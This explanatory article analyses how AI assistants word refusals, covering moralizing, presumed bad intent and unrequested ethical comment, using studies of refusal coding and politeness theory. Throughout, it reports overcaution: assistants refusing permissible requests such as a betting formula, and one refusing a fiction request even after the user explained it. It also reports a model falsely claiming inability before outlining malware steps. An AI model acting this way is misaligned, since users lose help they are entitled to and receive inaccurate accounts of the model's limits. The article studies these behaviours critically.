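# Lecturing Tone in AI Assistants: How a Model Declines, Apart from Whether It Declines

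## Whether an assistant declines and how it declines

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that replies to requests in ordinary language. It uses a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of writing how text tends to continue. Developers train assistants to decline some requests, and each time an assistant does, we can judge both whether it should have declined and how it did so. A *refusal* is any reply that does not deliver what the user asked for, whatever its tone. A reply has a *lecturing tone*, also called preachy or scolding, when it tells users off, treats them with suspicion, or offers unrequested moral remarks. This tone can appear both in refusals and in replies that give users everything they asked for.

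*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), a study of how people rate chatbot replies, uses the example request "Provide a betting formula with changing odds to recover losses." To win back losses *L* and finish with a profit *P* at decimal odds *d* (the total a bookmaker pays back per unit staked), the next stake has to be (*L* + *P*) / (*d* − 1). At even odds, this means doubling the stake after each loss, a betting system known as the martingale. Betting is legal in many countries, and the formula doesn't help anyone hurt other people. An assistant could reply to this request in at least four ways.

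| | Without a lecture | With a lecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers** | (a) "Add the profit you want to what you have lost, and divide by the decimal odds minus one. If you are 30 down and want to end 10 up, at odds of 3.0 you stake 20. Stakes climb fast in a losing run, so check how many losses your money would survive." | (b) "I do not encourage or promote gambling or betting activities. Money means more when you have earned it honestly. However, here is the formula: add the profit you want to what you have lost, and divide by the decimal odds minus one." |
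| **Declines** | (c) "I can't help with betting systems. I can show you how to turn odds into probabilities, if that's useful." | (d) "I won't help with this. Gambling your way out of losses is irresponsible and wrong. And if the money you lost belonged to someone else, no formula will make that less of a theft." |

The first sentence of (b) comes from the reply in Pasch's example; the rest of the grid is illustrative. The replies in each row differ only in how the assistant treats the user. Replies (a) and (b) give the same formula, and (c) and (d) withhold it.

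The right-hand column contains three forms of lecturing tone. *Moralizing* is telling the user that the request, or the user, is morally wrong, as (d) does with "irresponsible and wrong". *Presumed bad intent* is wording that treats the user as probably meaning harm, without evidence in the request. The remark about theft in (d) is a clear case, since the user mentioned losses and gave no hint that the money was anyone else's. *Unrequested ethical comment* is adding moral remarks to an answer when the user did not ask for ethical guidance, as in the first two sentences of (b). The forms can overlap. If (b) were sharper and called the user's betting shameful, it would also be moralizing. The warning at the end of (a) states a fact about how the formula behaves that anyone planning to use it would want to know, so it fits none of these forms.

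Real replies fall into all four cells. Pasch trained a classifier to sort replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Among roughly 100,000 replies, it found 2,655 ethical refusals, which decline on grounds of harm, illegality or impropriety. It found nearly half as many ethical disclaimers (1,235), which state a moral or legal concern and then attempt an answer anyway, as (b) does. Another 3,202 replies were technical refusals, which cite something the model cannot do or does not know. The counts are approximate, because the classifier was right about 88% of the time on examples it wasn't trained on. The classifier also sorts refusals by reason, not tone. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal, in answer to a question about hacking a computer, is a single apologetic sentence with no reproach.

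*Lecture* therefore doesn't mean the same as *refusal on ethical grounds*, though some definitions in the literature blur the distinction. *Refusal Steering* (2025), a paper on controlling how models respond to sensitive topics, lists "Moral Lecturing/Preaching" as a response type in which the model spends most of its reply on why the question is problematic. That definition fits (d) well but misses (b), where the model lectures for two sentences and then gives the formula.

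### Over-refusal is a separate fault

*Over-refusal* is declining a request that the assistant could safely have answered. Replies (c) and (d) both do this, though (c) is polite. Fixing over-refusal would get the gambler the formula, but the assistant could still open with a lecture on honest work. Fixing only the tone would soften reply (d) into (c), which still withholds the formula. When the assistant should decline, as with a request for a plan to break into a neighbour's wifi network, only the tone of the refusal can be wrong. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to behave, accordingly lists unreasonable refusals, unneeded assumptions of bad intent and moralizing as separate faults.

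Models also differ in how they decline plainly harmful requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 such requests to each of 16 models and coded whether each reply complied, what reason it gave if it did not, and how it worded the refusal. Of the refusals, 70% gave ethical grounds and 23% were *bare refusals*, which give no substantive reason. (Pasch classes the apologetic sentence as an ethical refusal, but it would be bare under this scheme, so the two studies' figures are not exactly comparable.) The rates varied widely between models. Of the refusals by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 92% were bare, while 92% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were ethical.

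### How an assistant gets its manner

An assistant's manner of declining has to come from training, because no programmer writes its replies. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, including sermons, forum arguments, advice columns and pharmacy leaflets. In learning to continue these documents, it learns to write as different characters, such as a preacher or a pharmacist. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the assistant that users meet as one such character, which later training draws out and refines.

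That later training relies heavily on *preference data*. Raters see two replies to the same request and mark the better one, many thousands of times. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, on these choices so that it can score any reply. In the usual formulation, if one reply scores *x* points more than another, the predicted chance that a rater would prefer it is 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant produces large numbers of new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards replies that score well. The preference data record only which reply the rater chose, so they can miss objections to tone. A rater who picks (b) over a reply with a wrong formula may have intensely disliked the homily in (b).

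An *LLM judge* is a language model that compares or grades replies in place of a human rater, which is much cheaper. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. That figure covers preferences in general, and tone can be harder to judge. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label their refusals and checked its labels against human ones on 77 of them. The labels matched on 91% for whether a refusal condemned the request, but on only 81% for whether it nudged the user towards a supposedly more virtuous alternative.

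A judge of either kind needs some standard, and developers increasingly write theirs down. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe an early method of this sort at Anthropic, in which a short list of written principles took the place of human labels for harmfulness. It ran in two stages:

- An assistant with training only in helpfulness answered a harmful request, criticized its own answer in the light of a principle, and rewrote it. In one example, about getting into a neighbour's wifi, the first answer recommended an app. The rewrite called the act an invasion of privacy and strongly advised against it. The researchers trained a new model on rewrites of this kind.
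- The new model wrote pairs of replies, and an LLM judge chose between them by principles such as which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Some 183,000 of these machine judgements, mixed with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained the reward model.

Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused controversial questions with stock lines like "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues traced this to crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks), who had rewarded evasive replies. The new assistant was almost never evasive. It engaged with harmful requests and explained its objections to them. With too much training, however, it could become "overly harsh" or pad its replies with stock reassurance, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to steer the judge away from accusatory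 replies, and by their own informal reading the behaviour improved. On the grid, reducing evasion had moved refusals from (c) towards (d), and the researchers had to correct the tone separately to move them back.

### Why tone is a matter of character

A lecturing tone differs from faults of style, such as overlong answers or too many bullet points, because it implies something about the reader. An assistant that moralizes acts as the user's judge. One that presumes bad intent treats the user as a suspect, and one that adds unrequested ethical comment treats someone who came for a formula as a pupil. None of these attitudes is specific to betting. An assistant that habitually treats adults as pupils can do so just as easily when they ask about wine, tax or the plot of a violent short story.

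The way assistants are trained gives some reason to expect a habit of lecturing to spread to other conversations. Marks and colleagues propose that, for any reply used in training, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request, because training on it makes the assistant more like that character in general. On this account, rewarding the homily in (b) makes the assistant more like someone who delivers homilies. Askell and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that learns always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, may come to see itself as an entity that protects itself first. That is Anthropic's working belief about its own models, and Marks and colleagues, also writing for Anthropic, are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers. Experiments on models other than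 the frontier laboratories' own products also offer support. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three openly available models to take on 11 personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one, and found broad changes in the preferences the models displayed as well as in their surface manner.

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from Li and colleagues, who collected replies again from 13 of their models, using 262 prompts, 124 of them new. They compared how often each model apologized, condemned the request, offered alternatives and so on. The new profiles correlated with the original ones at .977, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. How a model declines therefore depends far more on the model than on the particular prompts. It also varies somewhat with the topic: refusals about suicide and self-harm showed the most sympathy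 and the least condemnation. Even so, about 40% of those refusals presented the request as wrong, to people who may already feel a good deal of shame. This looks like a disposition with some sensitivity to context, which is roughly what people mean when they talk about each other's character.

### The complaint from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and objections to its manner soon followed. In a thread on the company's forum, *How best to get (Chat)GPT 'personality' changed/removed/toned-down by OpenAI?*, a user complained that the chatbot started "moralizing as part of the reply" in any discussion of race, injury or hate speech. The user wanted the caveats moved to a separate line at the bottom, not removed. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, volunteered a similar complaint when the podcaster Lex Fridman (2023) interviewed him in March 2023 for *#367*. According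 to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he said, "I don't like the feeling of being scolded by a computer". Altman called the reaction "visceral" and expected OpenAI to do better.

The complaint persisted three years later. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced fewer unnecessary refusals and, as a separate improvement, fewer moralizing preambles. Li and colleagues found that models released by OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0 and 4%. OpenAI's refusals also became more openly judgemental between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, while those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 were already judgemental at the start of the period. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's announcement, because the preambles it describes come before answers, and Li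 and colleagues measured refusals of harmful requests. A company can therefore remove the moralizing from (b) while its refusals move from (c) to (d).

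## The wording that turns a refusal into a lecture

Replies (c) and (d) to the gambler withhold the same formula and differ in only a few phrases. Sociologists and linguists studied such phrases long before chatbots existed, and much of their work starts from the idea of *face*. In *Interaction Ritual*, the sociologist Goffman (1967) defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" by the way he comes across in an encounter. A man who asks a colleague for a small loan comes across as someone solvent who has had a bad week. If the colleague asks what became of the last loan, the man no longer comes across that way, and he will probably feel what Goffman calls "ashamed and inferior". To avoid such scenes, people usually go along with the way others present themselves, whether or not they believe it.

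According to Goffman, people can disagree and still respect each other's face if the disagreement implies nothing about the other person that they would be unwilling to imply about themselves. This is a good test for refusals. Most gamblers could accept that they have asked for something the assistant doesn't do, but few would describe themselves as irresponsible, let alone as thieves.

*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) divides face into *positive face*, the wish for others to approve of one's self-image and aims, and *negative face*, the wish to act without interference. Any refusal, even the polite reply (c), threatens both, because it rejects something the person wants and obstructs what they were about to do. Criticism further damages positive face, and unrequested advice further damages negative face because it presses the person towards another course of action.

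In Brown and Levinson's model, the weight of a threat is the sum of the social distance between the two people, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how serious an imposition their culture considers the act. The greater the sum, the more softening we should expect. Critics have called the theory ethnocentric, as Salazar Campillo, Safont-Jordà and Codina-Espurz (2009) note in *Refusal Strategies*, a review of research on how people refuse. Customs do vary, and in one study they describe, Latin American participants said they could not give a direct no to someone who had invited them.

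Goffman was also writing about interactions between people, and someone typing to a program has no other person to lose face in front of. Altman's complaint about being scolded by a computer suggests that a scolding can still sting.

People tend to soften refusals by apologizing, giving an excuse, suggesting another time, praising the idea or thanking the other person for asking. Salazar Campillo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turnbull and Saxton telephoned students to invite them to join a study of reactions to electric shock. Of the 70 refusals, 44% were some form of "I can't" and 33% named an obstacle, such as work. Only 7% expressed unwillingness. Turnbull and Saxton's five categories cover all the refusals, and none is for criticism of the request, even though some students might have been expected to criticize a study involving electric shocks.

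People sometimes refuse a request by criticizing it. Salazar Campillo and colleagues give the example of telling an employee that this is no time to ask for a pay rise. They class this as an indirect strategy, which they consider milder than a flat no. Li and colleagues treat criticism as an extra threat to face. Li and colleagues' view is easier to accept, since most employees would rather hear "I can't this year" than hear that they were wrong to ask.

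### Where the reason places the blame

The reason given for a refusal also affects how it comes across. *A closer look at explanations in refusals* (Fang and Zhao, 2026) sorts reasons by whether the cause lies inside or outside the speaker and whether the speaker could control it. Fang and Zhao draw on the psychologist Bernard Weiner, who found that people readily forgive an absence caused by a broken-down car (outside, uncontrollable) or a broken leg (inside, uncontrollable) but are more likely to get angry at "I didn't want to go." When they asked 100 Chinese university students to write refusals for various situations, the students mostly gave reasons beyond their control.

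An assistant's reasons distribute responsibility too. Suppose a user asks how to read a flatmate's messages in secret:

- "I can't access phones" puts the responsibility on the assistant and its limits.
- "My guidelines don't allow this" puts it on a third party, the company that wrote the guidelines.
- "Spying on people is wrong" puts it on the user, whose request becomes the thing at fault.

An assistant that gives a moral reason for refusing could have helped, unlike a person who declines because of a broken leg. It chose not to, and it justifies that choice by finding fault with the person who asked.

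An honest assistant can use few of the gentler excuses, such as being ill, busy or short of money. A claim of inability may also be false. In an example Li and colleagues used to illustrate their coding scheme, a small model called Zephyr declined to write disguised malware because it was "not capable of writing code", then outlined the steps for making some. Guidelines are often the real reason for a refusal, but Li and colleagues regard citing them as a way of shirking responsibility. An assistant that has to give a reason and can't honestly claim inability will often end up discussing the merits of the request, which may partly explain why moral reasons are so common.

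### A scheme for coding refusals

Li and colleagues developed these ideas into a coding scheme with three layers:

- *Action* records whether a reply delivers what the user asked for in full, in part or not at all. Coders go by what the reply contains. If an assistant announces a refusal and then supplies the instructions, the reply counts as compliance. Only refusals go on to the other two layers.
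- *Rationale* records the main reason. A refusal can be bare, technical or ethical, or it can be a *policy refusal*, which cites the assistant's own rules. If an assistant gives several reasons, the one closest to the refusing phrase decides. "As an AI" does not count as a reason.
- *Realization* records how the assistant words the refusal. It can be explicit ("I won't write that") or implicit ("I don't feel comfortable"), with any of 11 added features. These include apologies, hedges, expressions of empathy and offers of other help.

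Three of the added features account for most of what users would recognize as a lecture. *Negative stance* is an explicit statement that the request, or the intention behind it, is wrong, for example that it is inappropriate, harmful, unethical or illegal. Calling a request inappropriate because it involves sexually explicit content counts, but just pointing out that it involves such content does not. *Normative suggestion* is proposing a different course of action and presenting it as better than what the user had in mind.

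A *statement of principle* is a general moral platitude, such as "No one should be harmed," that the assistant has not adapted to the request. People also appeal to principle when they refuse, but the example in Salazar Campillo and colleagues' review, "It goes against my beliefs!", is about the speaker and leaves the other person free to believe something else. The assistant's platitude applies to everyone and implies that the user needs reminding of it.

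Here is an invented refusal to the user with the flatmate, coded phrase by phrase:

| Phrase | Code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but" | Apology | Softens the refusal at a small cost to the assistant's own standing |
| "I can't help you read your flatmate's messages." | Explicit refusal | Turns down the request |
| "Spying on someone you live with is a betrayal." | Ethical rationale and negative stance | Gives a reason and blames the user |
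| "Trust is the foundation of any home." | Statement of principle | Offers a truism the user already knows |
| "Instead of snooping, the mature thing to do is to talk to them." | Normative suggestion | Ranks the user's plan below the assistant's |
| "I can help you work out what to say." | Alternative offer | Keeps some help available |

Without the mention of betrayal, the truism and the advice about maturity, the refusal would be "I'm sorry, but I can't help you read your flatmate's messages. If you want to raise something with them, I can help you work out what to say." The user gets the same decision and the same offer. Both versions mention talking to the flatmate, but only the longer one treats it as a test of the user's character.

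### What the models did

Li and colleagues took 132 of their 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals, and the other 68 from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm, from violent crime to copyright. The researchers tested 12 models, four of them both with and without a reasoning mode in which the model works through a problem before replying. Counting those four twice gives a panel of 16, which produced 3,200 replies. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, coded all the replies using the human coders' instructions and 25 worked examples. Two of the researchers separately coded 100 replies by hand to check its work.

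The models refused 77% of the time and complied, at least in part, 21% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, a safety filter blocked the reply before the user would have seen anything. Of the refusals, 6% cited policy, 1% were technical, and the rest were ethical or bare. GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 together produced more than two thirds of the bare refusals. GPT-4o relied on a stock apology, and 72% of its bare refusals were identical.

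The models were also very direct. They worded 90% of their refusals explicitly, and the judge found no hedges such as "I don't think I can". This is brusque by the standards of the human research, but it isn't lecturing. A hedge leaves the other person room to ask again, and in conversation people who persist sometimes get a yes. An assistant declining to help with a weapon has good reason not to leave that room. The models often softened their refusals instead by offering different help (55% of refusals) or providing some straight away (39%).

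The moral features varied much more. This table gives the percentage of each model's refusals that were bare or contained a given feature, for ten of the models without reasoning mode:

| Model | Bare | Apology | Negative stance | Normative suggestion | Statement of principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 94 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 40 | 55 | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 4 | 61 | 50 | 1 |
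| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 40 | 88 | 54 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 78 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 82 | 29 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 91 | 44 | 12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 | 25 | 78 | 38 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 | 61 | 72 | 48 | 19 |

Across the full panel, the average model took a negative stance in about 64% of its refusals. Moral platitudes were rare outside Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen models. When the other recent models moralized, they mostly did so about the particular request.

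Neither model size nor reasoning explains much of this variation. The small and large Llama models differed by an average of only 2.4 percentage points across the realization features. Turning on reasoning changed these features by an average of 2 points, though it raised normative suggestions from 48% to 61% in Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues suspect that the differences come from how each developer trains its models.

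### Apologies and moral judgement

In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, the linguist Zappavigna (2025) found that chatbots often both apologise and lecture when they refuse unsafe requests. She analysed a corpus of these refusals using *appraisal*, a framework for classifying how language expresses evaluations. One of its categories, propriety, covers judgements about whether someone's conduct is ethical. The chatbots opened with an apology and then made the matter sound more serious. They made judgements of propriety throughout the refusals and advised users about what was "important" and "not appropriate".

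One of Li and colleagues' coding examples follows this pattern closely. Asked a violently racist question, OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 began with "I'm sorry" and then said that promoting violence was "not appropriate or ethical". The assistant first defers to the user by apologising, then assumes moral authority over them by judging the request.

The table shows that apology and condemnation can occur in any combination. GPT-4o nearly always apologized and almost never condemned. Qwen3-32B usually did both, Claude Opus 4.6 condemned without apologizing, and Llama 3.1 70B mostly did neither. An apology therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a lecture will follow, and developers can't remove a lecture by adding an apology.

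Apologies became less common between early 2024 and early 2026. Li and colleagues cite this decline as evidence when they suggest that safety training may be making recent models more morally superior in tone. OpenAI's models fit this account. Apologies almost disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, while negative stance rose from 4% to 61%. Anthropic's models fit it less well. From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.6, apologies fell from 40% to zero, but negative stance also fell, from 88% to 78%, and normative suggestions fell by about half. Sonnet 4.6 is curter than Sonnet 3.7 but, on these measures, slightly less preachy.

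### Is it wrong to call a harmful request harmful?

We might reasonably ask whether the models did anything wrong, since a safety classifier had labelled every prompt in the study unsafe. One user asked where to stab someone in order to paralyse them, and it is hard to see what respectable self-image a reply could damage there. The comparison with human manners is also weaker than it looks. The human studies above mostly concern invitations, favours and suggestions, and most people would probably not apologise either when refusing to help a stranger with a stabbing.

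Some of the other prompts are less clear-cut. Twenty-five of the 200 fell under sexual content, which covers erotica, and ten under specialized advice, which includes medical, legal and financial questions. An adult who asks for an erotic story and is told the request is inappropriate has been morally judged for something that is often legal and that many people see nothing wrong with. The code for negative stance also covers more than moralizing. It includes the words "harmful" and "illegal", which can be used to state facts about consequences or the law. Li and colleagues applied it to a model's advice against disabling the heat protection on a commercial coffee roaster, which is a warning about fire. The 64% average is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how often these models moralize when they refuse.

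For plainly harmful requests, there is a good case for briefly stating the harm, because it gives the user a reason and users in experiments tend to rate unexplained refusals poorly. But an assistant can give an ethical reason without passing judgement on the request. "I can't help you read your flatmate's messages without their agreement" gives the moral reason in full, and the user can accept it without accepting an insult. GPT-5.3 gave ethical grounds in 87% of its refusals but took a negative stance in only 61%, so in at least a quarter of them it gave an ethical reason without calling the request wrong. Anything an assistant adds after the reason, such as the truism about trust or the remark about maturity, is harder to defend because it makes the user lose some face and tells them nothing useful.

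Li and colleagues found that condemnation did not grow with the seriousness of the request, although we would expect justified condemnation to do so. The models were most explicit when refusing requests about sexual and violent crimes, but their most judgemental language appeared in response to other requests. Some of the sympathy they expressed when refusing the sexual and violent requests implied that the user was ill or dangerous, which is not much kinder. This mismatch between condemnation and seriousness makes the condemnation look more like a habit than a measured response to the request.

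Lecturing seems most likely to hurt someone when a refusal concerns self-harm. Li and colleagues contrast the negative stance in about 40% of these refusals with British clinical guidance, which asks staff to be non-judgemental towards people who harm themselves. The figure is based on only 15 prompts and combines different kinds of remark. In one coding example, a model called self-harm "a destructive behavior", which could be a warning or a reproach, though someone who is already ashamed may well take it as a reproach. In another example, GPT-5.3 avoided the problem by declining to give instructions and going straight to sources of help.

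Li and colleagues coded text but did not ask users how the refusals made them feel. Their results show how often the models used wording that politeness theory predicts will hurt, but not whether it does.

### Why subtle lecturing is hard to count

Open condemnation is fairly easy to identify. The judge and the human coders agreed on negative stance with a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.791. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. If two coders agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *c* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

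GPT-5.5 and the humans agreed on normative suggestion 81% of the time, but chance alone would have given about 53%, so kappa was only 0.585. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 found a normative suggestion in about 33 of the 77 refusals, while the humans found one in about 22. If GPT-5.5 over-applied the label to the same extent throughout the study, the average rate of 37% across the panel should be nearer 25%.

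Claude Opus 4.8 made the opposite mistake when Li and colleagues gave it the same task. It caught only 6 of the 20 normative suggestions that the humans had marked in the refusals it coded. Its kappa was 0.237 with the humans and 0.408 with the other judge. In all 14 cases it missed, Opus 4.8 recorded a plain offer of help, some actual help, or both. In the flatmate example, this would mean coding "the mature thing to do is to talk to them" as a helpful idea about talking to the flatmate.

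The two human coders agreed on every one of these cases, so people can learn to draw the distinction. However, the coders had written the scheme themselves and had discussed their disagreements over three rounds of practice before the test. A developer who relied on Opus 4.8 with the same instructions to find this kind of lecturing would miss more than two thirds of the cases the coders marked.

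## Presumed bad intent and unrequested ethical comment

The figures from Li and colleagues come from refusals of harmful requests, so they don't cover the suspicion and moral comment that users meet in ordinary conversations. In those conversations, a lecture starts from a guess about what the user intends or has failed to consider.

### How a model guesses at motive

People seldom tell a chatbot why they want to know something, so most messages contain little evidence of motive. A single word can then influence the model's response far too much. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured this effect in eight openly available models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant word to the end of each of 20 harmless prompts that the small model Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. They chose the words that pushed the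 model's internal state furthest towards refusal, mainly sexual terms, slurs and names for violent crimes. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher with these words than with neutral ones. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model responded as though the user had asked about the added word.

Words that belong in the sentence have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues also took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one word in each with an innocuous synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, although the requests meant the same thing. Replacing a word that played no part in the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

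*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains how safety training can produce this sensitivity. Developers train models on harmful requests paired with refusals, but those requests also contain ordinary wording. In "Give me step-by-step instructions for stealing a car", only the last three words are about theft, but the model can learn to associate the first five with refusal as well. The study calls such wording a *refusal trigger*. In the tested models' internal representations, harmless queries that the models rejected lay closer to these triggers than harmless queries they accepted. Both studies concern refusal, and an assistant can refuse over a word without accusing anyone. But they suggest that when an assistant does accuse a user, it may have little evidence.

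A missing reason can also count against a user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) describes a way to find out what a model assumes a user wants, which is to ask the model. The paper is mainly about flattery. For example, a model may reassure someone who asks "did I do something wrong" because it assumes they want comfort. Its user study found that people expect different things when they ask a model a question than when they ask a person the same question. Models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for this. We might ask a stranger why they want to know how to open a locked phone, but people don't usually give a reason when they look something up in an encyclopaedia. A model that misses this difference could mistake ordinary brevity for evasiveness, though the study did not test for that.

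Models that presume bad intent in users are not cynical about people in general. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared how models and humans explained a whistleblower's behaviour. The models attributed it more to duty and concern for others, and less to self-interest and intent to harm, than humans did. In free text, the model they tested rarely volunteered a bad motive, but it readily gave one when the scenario supplied a reason. Suspicion of users therefore seems to come more from safety training than from a bleak view of human nature learned in pretraining.

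### From accusation to concern

Suspicion is easiest to recognize when a reply openly accuses the user, such as "I won't help you break into someone's phone" in response to a person who has forgotten a passcode. Some replies imply it more mildly, by giving information only on the pretence that nobody will use it. *Refusal Steering* treats this as a separate response type, and its example about computer security begins "Hypothetically speaking, and purely from an academic cybersecurity perspective". The phrase implies that a practical interest in security would be disreputable, although anyone who runs a network has a practical interest in it.

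Other replies withhold help until the user explains their purpose. Asking is reasonable if the answer would change the help, as when a pharmacist asks who a medicine is for. It becomes an interrogation if the assistant would use the answer only to clear the user of suspicion.

An offer of help can also imply an accusation, as in two refusals that Li and colleagues cite. When refusing the request about where to stab someone, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recommended a mental health professional in case the user was "experiencing thoughts about harming others". When asked for chatrooms that distribute child abuse material, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and named a confidential helpline for people "struggling with attraction to children". Li and colleagues argue that such concern *pathologizes* users by presenting their requests as signs of illness or moral deficiency, and that it can be as judgemental as open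 condemnation.

Their argument is stronger for the first example. The user may have been a thriller writer, a troll or someone in a rage, none of which implies mental illness. In the second example, the request is fair evidence of the desire, and a confidential helpline may be the most useful response. Li and colleagues recorded expressions of sympathy in 23% of refusals about sex-related crimes and 8% of those about hate. Those figures include both well-judged care and stock phrases, so they don't show how often models pathologize users.

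### What an accusation achieves

Suppose that 1,000 people ask an assistant "How do I get into a phone without the passcode?" and that five of them mean harm. The other 995 have forgotten their own code, bought a second-hand phone, or want photographs from the phone of a parent who died. If the assistant declines plainly, none of the 1,000 get the method. If it declines with "I won't help you spy on people", it withholds nothing more from the five and wrongly accuses the other 995.

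Serious harm can justify refusing everyone, but it doesn't make an accusation of bad intent more accurate. Let *p* be the share of senders who mean harm, *H* the harm that an answer would let each of them do, and *B* the good it would do each of the others. In this simple model, refusing is better than answering when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If *p* is 0.005, the harm has to be more than 199 times the benefit, which is plausible for a question about nerve agents and much less so for one about phones. But an accusation is a claim about the person, so how often it is true depends only on *p*. With the same *p*, it would be false for 995 of every 1,000 people who asked either question.

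Stating a fact may deter the five as well as a reproach would. "Getting into someone else's phone without permission is a crime in many countries" gives them a reason to stop without accusing anyone. An accusation might shame one of the five into giving up, and if the harm is grave enough, deterring one person could outweigh many insults. But someone who intends harm can also open a new chat and reword the question.

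Offers of help are easier to justify when benefit and burden are weighed in the same way. A helpline number may be very useful to the few who need it, and everyone else can read it in a second. Most of the burden comes from diagnosing the user. A nurse who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous can easily skip "If someone may have taken too much, call emergency services now," but will find it harder to skip "It sounds as if you're in a very dark place."

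Context can change the odds that a user means harm. Suppose that four of the five people who mean harm write "hack into a phone", and so do 196 of the other 995. Then 2% of the people who use the phrase mean harm. That is four times the original rate, but an accusation would still be wrong 98 times in 100. Now suppose that three of the five add that their ex mustn't find out, and only one of the 995 says anything similar. Then three in four people who write this mean harm. The remark about the ex is much better evidence than "hack into a phone" because innocent people hardly ever make it.

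At that point the assistant is no longer presuming bad intent, because the request itself contains evidence of it. It can reasonably decline something it would otherwise have answered, and be warier for the rest of the conversation. It can also limit its wording to what the user has said. "I won't help you get into your ex's phone without her knowing" is fair to all four of these people, but "You're stalking her" is unfair to the one with an innocent explanation. Whether the assistant should add a moral objection depends on more than how likely bad intent is.

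A press complaint from July 2026 illustrates suspicion without evidence. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes asking Claude Sonnet 5 to help with a story in which aliens deliver lost texts that cast doubt on some religious claims. Claude refused, and kept refusing after Grush explained that it was fiction, as if the explanation were a trick. When Grush entered the same prompts in a new conversation, the same model worked through the scenario without comment. Because the prompts were identical, their wording can't have justified the suspicion.

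This is one writer's experience. In a poll attached to the article, 36% of 168 respondents called Claude "way too preachy" and 39% reported no problems. The respondents were self-selected, so we can't infer from the poll how common the problem is.

### Telling a warning from a homily

An assistant can add unrequested ethical comment without suspecting the user of anything. The comment may come before the answer, as a preamble about what the assistant does and doesn't endorse, or after it, as a reminder to act responsibly. In creative work, it can spoil the product. If a user asks for a story about a burglar who gets away with it, and the burglar repents on the last page, the user hasn't received the story they asked for. Adding a moral to a summary also makes the summary inaccurate, because a reader who hasn't seen the original will assume the moral came from it.

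Stripping out every unrequested remark would be a mistake, since some are useful warnings. We can sort them by asking whether the remark is new to the user, whether it could change the user's decision, and whether the user asked for it. Anything the user asked for belongs in the answer. Any other remark should be both likely to be new and capable of changing the decision. Here is how some invented examples fare:

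| Request | Added remark | New? | Could change the decision? | Asked for? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter telling a landlord that the tenant will stop paying rent until the heating works | "In some places a landlord can evict you for this even if the heating is broken." | Probably | Yes | No | Keep |
| A note declining a father's wedding invitation, with the question "Am I being unfair?" | A view on whether it is unfair | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Keep |
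| A summary of a report on a bribery case | "This shows the importance of integrity in business." | No | No | No | Cut |
| A recipe for lobster | "Remember that lobsters are living creatures." | No | Hardly | No | Cut |
| A recipe for lobster | "There is evidence that lobsters feel pain. Stunning one first may spare it some." | Quite possibly | Yes | No | Keep, briefly |

Both remarks about lobsters raise the same moral issue, but only the longer one gives the cook a fact and something to do about it. The hardest thing to judge is whether a remark will be new to the user, because the assistant has to guess what a stranger already knows. If it assumes too little, it insults the user by treating an adult as someone who has never thought about where lobster comes from.

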